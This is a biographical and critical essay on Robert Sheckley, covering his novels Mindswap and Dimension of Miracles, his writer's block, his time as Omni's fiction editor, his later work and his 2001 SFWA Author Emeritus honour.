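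The broker, as pleasant as the finance man in "Cost of Living", explains that if Marvin breaks a leg on Mars, the law will require somebody to break Marvin's own leg when he gets home, "in as scientific and painless a manner as possible". Marvin signs. On Mars he finds that Kraggash has promised the same body to other customers, twelve of them according to a newspaper, and has disappeared with Marvin's body. A clothing merchant bought the Martian body thirty-eight hours before Marvin did, so Marvin has six hours to find another one or die. The detective on the case has failed to solve his last 158 cases, but he is confident because he believes his luck must change.

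Marvin, who began as a tourist, is now a migrant worker. A labour dealer tells him that a machine can do anything he can do, and do it better, but not more cheaply, and sends him to the planet Melde to collect ganzer eggs, its only export. The first egg he catches can talk. It asks what it has ever done to him, then prays for its wife and lame child until he lets it go. An adult ganzer, an enormous lizard, pins him down and is about to bite his head off when it mentions that this is only a job. Ganzers live by exporting Melden hides, and each species thinks itself civilised and the other a beast. This ganzer is another hired mind, a man from Saranac Lake, not far from Stanhope. The episode is the best made in the book, because each absurd job explains the other.

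The broker had also warned Marvin about metaphoric deformation, in which a traveller who meets too many strange things begins to see them as familiar ones. The sufferer might take a giant for a windmill, the reverse of Don Quixote's mistake. It happens to Marvin on Celsus V, where he occupies the burrow and insect-like body of a crooked official and wears a nose ring that may be a bomb. He goes out for the evening and finds himself on the wooden sidewalk of a Western town, where a saddle tramp tells him that he has overloaded his powers of analogy.

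After this the novel changes genre every few pages. Marvin rescues a woman, Cathy, from a bridge, and they part in a conversation made largely of song titles. An expert in the Theory of Searches guides him to a Spanish-looking village to wait for her. His uncle, mother and father wander past first, because every search succeeds while the theory is working, even searches nobody wanted. The story then moves through a dungeon, a masked executioner and a chase into the Twisted World, a region where any rule, including this one, may be false.

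EBSCO's *Mindswap by Robert Sheckley* classes the book as New Wave, the movement that brought literary experiment into science fiction in the 1960s. Metaphoric deformation gives Sheckley a clever excuse to parody anything he likes, since an overloaded mind might well fall back on the plots of old films. But the parody weakens the suspense. There is tension on Mars, where Marvin could die in six hours, but it hardly matters who wins in the Twisted World, where Kraggash turns into Ireland and Marvin invades him as a force of Danish berserkers.

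The ending is much better. Marvin recovers his body and goes home to Stanhope, where a cow looks like a cow. He worries that he may still be in the Twisted World, on a copy of the Earth with some detail wrong, so he checks. His father is tending his herds of rats and his mother is laying eggs. The oak trees still migrate south every year. Reassured, he marries the daughter of a local estate dealer. If his memory has changed along with the world, he could never find out.

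### *Dimension of Miracles* and Douglas Adams

Carmody, the hero of *Dimension of Miracles* (1968), wins the Galactic Sweepstakes by mistake. He collects his prize, a talkative creature that keeps changing species, and then has to get home through a series of alternative Earths, including one with argumentative dinosaurs and another with a city that behaves like a Jewish mother. He also meets a building contractor who claims to have built the Earth on a low budget for a bearded old man.

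Readers often compare *Dimension of Miracles* with Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which a bewildered Englishman also travels through an absurd universe and meets one of the people who built the Earth. SF Gateway's *Gateway Essentials* recommends Sheckley to anyone who thinks Adams "emerged from a vacuum". But Adams told Neil Gaiman, who interviewed him for *Don't Panic*, that he read Sheckley's novel only after writing the *Guide*. If so, the resemblance is a coincidence, though not an astonishing one, since a comic writer who imagines the Earth as a product will naturally imagine builders working to a budget.

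SF Encyclopedia considers *Options* (1975) probably the best novel of Sheckley's later period. Readers can take its science fiction as the hero's delusion or as his rehearsal of other lives. In *Crompton Divided*, a timid man crosses the galaxy to recover two parts of his personality, one jaded and one violent, that doctors had sent to other planets.

### The guided tour

John Clute, who wrote SF Encyclopedia's entry on Sheckley, traces the weakness of the novels to their heroes. He compares them to Voltaire's Candide, an innocent to whom things happen. He thinks such a hero does little harm to a short story, but his lack of drive leaves a novel's plot without any, and it becomes a "guided tour" of whatever Sheckley wants to mock. Kiniry adds that the characters are not interesting as people and that, outside *Immortality, Inc.*, Sheckley fails to fit his inventions together. Kiniry thinks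 *Dimension of Miracles* suffers least, because it is in effect a series of short stories.

Sheckley seems to have known that his heroes were dull. The people filming Blaine are the first to complain about his lack of reaction, and a job placement expert tells Marvin that he has "a definite aptitude as a victim". These are good jokes, but they do not make Marvin any more interesting. When Cathy leaves him, his guide tries to console him with sympathy, brutality, philosophy and psychology, and the reader is mostly waiting for the next joke.

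The guided tour is easier to defend. Bright Dreamers Book Reviews (2025) likens the satire in *Mindswap* to *Gulliver's Travels*, which few people read for Gulliver's personality. A satirist showing a mad society needs a visitor who does not know the rules, and if the visitor put things right, the satire would end. Sheckley alludes to Voltaire at the end of *Mindswap*, where Marvin decides that Stanhope may not be "the best of all possible worlds" but is the best he has seen.

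Swift, though, stays in each country long enough for the reader to learn how it works. Sheckley does this with the Hereafter business and with Melde, and his satire is strongest there, because readers need to know a rule to enjoy seeing it broken. Later he moves on too fast. Clute calls the shifting reality of *Dimension of Miracles* "disconcertingly arbitrary", and so is the last third of *Mindswap*, though Clute ranks that book among Sheckley's best novels.

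He singles out *The Status Civilization* as a real success, in which he thinks Sheckley gave his despair a proper shape. Its hero has a single society to understand and good reason to hurry. Publishers have not always shared this preference. The 2002 omnibus *Dimensions of Sheckley*, as listed on Goodreads, includes *Immortality, Inc.*, *Journey Beyond Tomorrow*, *Mindswap* and *Dimension of Miracles*, but leaves out *The Status Civilization*. SF Gateway does not recommend it to new readers either, so the looser books have evidently kept their admirers.

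## Omni, MIT and the Author Emeritus honour, 1970–2005

Around 1970 Sheckley left New York for the Spanish island of Ibiza, and his output fell sharply. He lived in a cheap farmhouse, worked until about noon, then drove into town for his mail and usually had lunch with friends. Money from film sales let him get by without writing much. Dealing with American editors from the island was slow, and he drifted out of touch with them. In *Sheckley, Robert 1928-*, he also blames drugs. He was taking sleeping pills, hashish and LSD, and he recalls trying to balance their effects against one another while writing became "a face-saving maneuver".

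Sheckley's "A Suppliant in Space" won the Jupiter Award for the best short story of 1973, and he also wrote *Options* and *Crompton Divided* in the 1970s. In 1979 an Ibiza gallery issued his novella *In a Land of Clear Colors* as an album with music by Brian Eno.

SF Encyclopedia suggests another reason for his difficulties. As a young man Sheckley had affectionately parodied the genre's adventure plots, and he may have been stuck once he could no longer use them seriously. His stories were becoming almost absurdist. In "The Petrified World", for example, a man named Lanigan lives where everything keeps changing shape and colour, and has nightmares about a place where things such as pavement stay the same. He ends up trapped in the nightmare, which is our world. Science fiction magazines did not always want such stories, and many went to *Playboy* and other slicks first.

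In the interview excerpts in Locus' *Robert Sheckley* (2003), Sheckley said he loved being called the first science fiction absurdist, but that absurdism had been a dead end for him in the United States. Readers abroad were more enthusiastic. He was very popular in France for some years, and at a signing in Russia the bookshop had two strongmen to hold back the crowd, though he admitted it was only about four people deep.

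In 1978 Sheckley gave a talk about his trouble writing, "On Working Method", at Eastercon, the annual British science fiction convention. SF Encyclopedia describes it as mordant black comedy about chronic writer's block. The magazine *Vector* printed it that autumn. According to an online encyclopedia article, *Robert Sheckley*, he later revised it as "How Pro Writers Really Write — Or Try To". Author Wars' *How Pro Writers Really Write--or Try To* lists the revised version in a 1982 *Omni* anthology and in his own selected stories of 1984.

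Drugs cannot fully explain Sheckley's writer's block. He gave them up in London after a terrible LSD trip, before he moved back to New York, but he still could not finish the novel he was working on.

### Fiction editor of *Omni*

Sheckley had started the novel *Dramocles: An Intergalactic Soap Opera* in Europe, signed a contract and spent the advance. He felt unable to return to short stories while he owed a publisher a book, so he was producing neither. Then Ben Bova, whom he did not know, unexpectedly offered him a job as fiction editor of *Omni*. The salary was good, and he would need to be in the office only three days a week.

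*Omni* was a glossy popular-science magazine that Bob Guccione, the publisher of *Penthouse*, launched in October 1978. It ran colour pictures and articles on subjects from serious science to parapsychology, with two or three stories in most issues. According to SF Encyclopedia's entry on *Omni*, it paid the highest rates in science fiction, and its circulation at times topped a million. It did not need fiction to sell copies, so its fiction editors could follow their own tastes. It also did not insist on hard science in its stories, which suited Sheckley.

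Bova had recently edited *Analog*, as *Astounding* was by then called, and had chosen *Omni*'s fiction from the start. When he took over the whole magazine, he needed a new fiction editor. Ellen Datlow, whom *Omni* hired as associate fiction editor at about the same time, explained the choice of Sheckley in an interview with Trish Wilson for *The Horror Zine*. She said Guccione and his partner, Kathy Keeton, had hired Bova, and Bova had hired Sheckley, because well-known names would make a magazine funded by *Penthouse* respectable to science fiction writers. Sheckley had little editing experience, but by Datlow's account his reputation mattered more.

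Neither Sheckley nor Datlow knew that a fiction editor normally reads the stories sent in by agents and established writers, while an assistant reads the slush, the pile of unsolicited manuscripts. Datlow read nearly everything first, handled all the rejections and passed on what she liked, though friends occasionally gave Sheckley manuscripts directly. They decided together what to buy, and Datlow edited it. Sheckley's job was very different from that of Gold, who edited heavily. Sheckley enjoyed it, but he enjoyed writing for the magazine even more.

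Reference works disagree about when Sheckley was fiction editor of *Omni*. SF Encyclopedia gives January 1980 to September 1981, while the career summary in *Sheckley, Robert 1928-* gives 1979 to 1982. The SF Encyclopedia dates follow the magazine's credits. Author Wars' *Omni, January 1980* lists him as fiction editor of that issue, and Datlow's name replaced his in October 1981. But magazines go to press well before their cover dates, and Datlow remembers Bova hiring him soon after a convention in late August 1979, so he probably started that autumn. The 1982 end date is harder to defend, because by her account he had quit by about the end of the summer of 1981. Sheckley says he stayed about two years, which fits Datlow's account.

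Since Sheckley and Datlow chose the stories together, it is difficult to credit him with any one of them. He may have had nothing to do with the Theodore Sturgeon serial that began in February 1980, as Bova could have bought it before Sheckley arrived. Later issues were varied. Big Sky Library lists Yasutaka Tsutsui's "Standing Woman" and an excerpt from Paddy Chayefsky's *Altered States* in February 1981. That September, *Omni* ran Jack Dann's "Going Under" and a three-page outline by Arthur C. Clarke for a film that Stanley Kubrick never made.

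The best-remembered story from these issues is probably "Johnny Mnemonic" (May 1981), about a man who carries other people's data in his head. William Gibson, who wrote it, was almost unknown. A small magazine had rejected an early version, which discouraged him so much that he gave up science fiction for a while. He recalled in *Lightspeed* that a friend told him he was a fool not to try *Omni*, and that his pay rose from about $27 to about $2,700 for a story of the same length. "Johnny Mnemonic" was nominated for a Nebula, and Gibson coined the word "cyberspace" in another *Omni* story in 1982. Sheckley very likely agreed to buy "Johnny Mnemonic", but if the office followed its usual practice, Datlow read it first and edited it.

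### Leaving to finish *Dramocles*

Sheckley spent his four free days a week and his holidays on *Dramocles*, but, he writes, "I had never been so stuck in my life." In his account, he asked after two years for a few weeks of unpaid leave, *Omni* refused, and he quit. Datlow says instead that he had already taken two months off in the summer of 1981 to write, leaving her in charge, and that Bova refused when he asked for a third. SF Encyclopedia also lists him as on leave from July. Datlow's version, which makes Bova look much more patient, is more convincing because it accounts for the leave.

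Bova hesitated to promote Datlow, who would be the first non-writer to run the fiction department. She pointed out that two *Omni* stories by George R. R. Martin had won Hugos in 1980 and that the magazine no longer needed a famous name. She got the job and kept it until the print magazine ended. According to Author Wars' *Omni, October 1981*, her first issue as fiction editor included a story that was noticeably the work of a computer program, Racter.

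When his severance pay ran out, Sheckley could not afford Manhattan. He and the writer Jay Rothbell bought an old car and a tent and drove to Florida, where they lived in state and national parks and ate mostly powdered camping food. He set up his typewriter on a folding table, and after some months he finished *Dramocles* at a campsite on Florida Bay.

It is hard to tell what cured him. He had also had plenty of free time on Ibiza, and at *Omni* he had been off drugs and had more than half the week to himself. Having no job, no flat and nothing else to do may have helped. Holt published the book in 1983, but SF Encyclopedia calls it "absent-minded".

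### A winter at MIT

When Sheckley delivered the manuscript in New York, he learned that his agent had sold *The Status Civilization* to the movies and that he was to write the script in England the following spring. In the meantime, Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, invited him to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as "his first Visiting Scholar". The career summary in *Sheckley, Robert 1928-* dates the visit to 1982. Since Sheckley left *Omni* in 1981, camped for months and returned one autumn, he was probably there in the winter of 1982–83.

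Minsky liked science fiction. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Minsky, Marvin*, he had advised Kubrick on the talking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and he later wrote a novel about artificial intelligence with Harry Harrison. Sheckley's essay covers the visit in a couple of sentences and does not mention what he did at MIT, what he and Minsky discussed or what he thought of the research.

In England, the film's director spent several days acting out his idea of the movie while Sheckley took notes. Sheckley wrote a draft in a month or two, and the director said he was pleased, but the project went no further. Sheckley eventually settled in Portland, Oregon.

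### Short stories again

From about 1990 Sheckley wrote short fiction prolifically again and published at least fifty new stories before his death, some of which he collected in *Uncanny Tales* (2003). He told Locus that a story took him between a day and a week, whereas with a novel he had much longer to doubt himself and throw everything out, which helps to explain why he returned to the form. Even so, he reckoned that he finished and sent out only about three stories in every five. He found ideas in his journal, which spared him the worry of sitting down to write a story. He also had a rule against following a sentence of 114 words with another of the same length.

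Sheckley also did a good deal of work with other writers or with other people's characters. He wrote a book with Harry Harrison for Harrison's *Bill, the Galactic Hero* series, and three comic fantasies with Roger Zelazny in which demons meddle with the order of the universe. He also wrote novels based on *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine*, the *Aliens* films and *Babylon 5*. Tie-in novels were an odd fit for him because their settings have to stay largely unchanged, and his best stories began by changing a rule.

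Two other projects were more his own. Three novels published between 1993 and 1997 follow Hob Draconian, a hippie detective who works from Ibiza. Sheckley said he had needed twenty years to write about the island. In *Godshome* (1999), a professor with personal troubles uses an ancient spell to get help from forgotten gods living in a retirement home.

### Author Emeritus

On 28 April 2001, two years after *Godshome*, the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of America (SFWA), the professional body that gives the Nebula Awards, made Sheckley its Author Emeritus at a ceremony in Beverly Hills. SFWA's *Nebula Awards Nominees and Winners* lists the honour under 2000, the year of the Nebulas presented that evening, so some biographies give the earlier date.

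SFWA's highest honour is Grand Master, which it gives to living writers for lifetime achievement. Robert Heinlein was the first, in 1975, and Frederik Pohl, Sheckley's old agent, received it in 1993. Philip José Farmer became Grand Master the same evening Sheckley became Author Emeritus, a lesser title that dates from 1995. According to Fancyclopedia 3's *SFWA Author Emeritus*, the title's stated purpose was to recognise senior writers who had made significant contributions but were "no longer active", or whose work was less widely known than it had been. The Author Emeritus gives a speech at the Nebula banquet. Some writers reportedly declined the title because they thought it a second prize or because it suggested their careers were over.

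The choice of Sheckley as Author Emeritus annoyed some members. The novelist Lawrence Watt-Evans, speaking for himself, said the honour was meant to let a once-prominent writer know "that he isn't forgotten", never to console people not good enough to be Grand Masters. Locus' *Electronic SFFH* (2001) reprinted his verdict that Sheckley was "a completely inappropriate choice". SF Encyclopedia objects that the title implied Sheckley had retired, when he clearly had not.

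SFWA could defend its choice under the honour's official wording. Sheckley was still active, but he met the second condition fairly well, since a Strange Horizons article that counts *Godshome* among his recent books describes his short fiction as essentially out of print. The main problem was the title, because "emeritus" ordinarily means retired. SFWA may have seen this too, as it briefly changed the name to Author of Distinction in 2004. Not everyone at the ceremony saw the honour as a slight, and the editor Scott Edelman reported that the weekend had honoured "our legends, Sheckley and Farmer". Sheckley never became a Grand Master.

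Sheckley joked about the Author Emeritus honour, telling Locus in 2003 that he had gone to the Nebulas, "where they told me I was a 'retired writer.'" He adapted a line he attributed to William Saroyan, that comedy is when you are dead but they cannot bury you because you are still laughing. Sheckley said they could not bury him because he was still writing. He had no plans to retire and hoped to die "slumped over the keyboard".

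### "Scenarios of doom"

The interview, which appeared when Sheckley was seventy-five, also touched on the future of the world. He said that a man gets old and finds that the problems he saw in his youth will not be solved in his lifetime, if ever. He called the belief that humanity can improve almost without limit an old doctrine, and said that "scenarios of doom", from big things like asteroids to small ones like anthrax, now made it harder to believe.

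Sheckley did not see the future as quite hopeless. He offered no evidence for this and suspected that the feeling "may be built into our condition", in which case it would reflect human nature rather than what is likely to happen. He also thought that life was there to enjoy, and he found it unattractive to pose as an "eternal dissident", always unhappy with the state of mankind. These views sound milder than his fiction, though "Cost of Living" and "Watchbird" do not propose reforms either.

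Sheckley was due to be a guest of honour at the World Science Fiction Convention in 2005 but was too ill to attend. He died four months later, on 9 December, in Poughkeepsie, New York. Earlier that year he was still taking on occasional writing jobs, including a chapter of *The Omega Egg*, a seventeen-part online novel written by several authors in turn.
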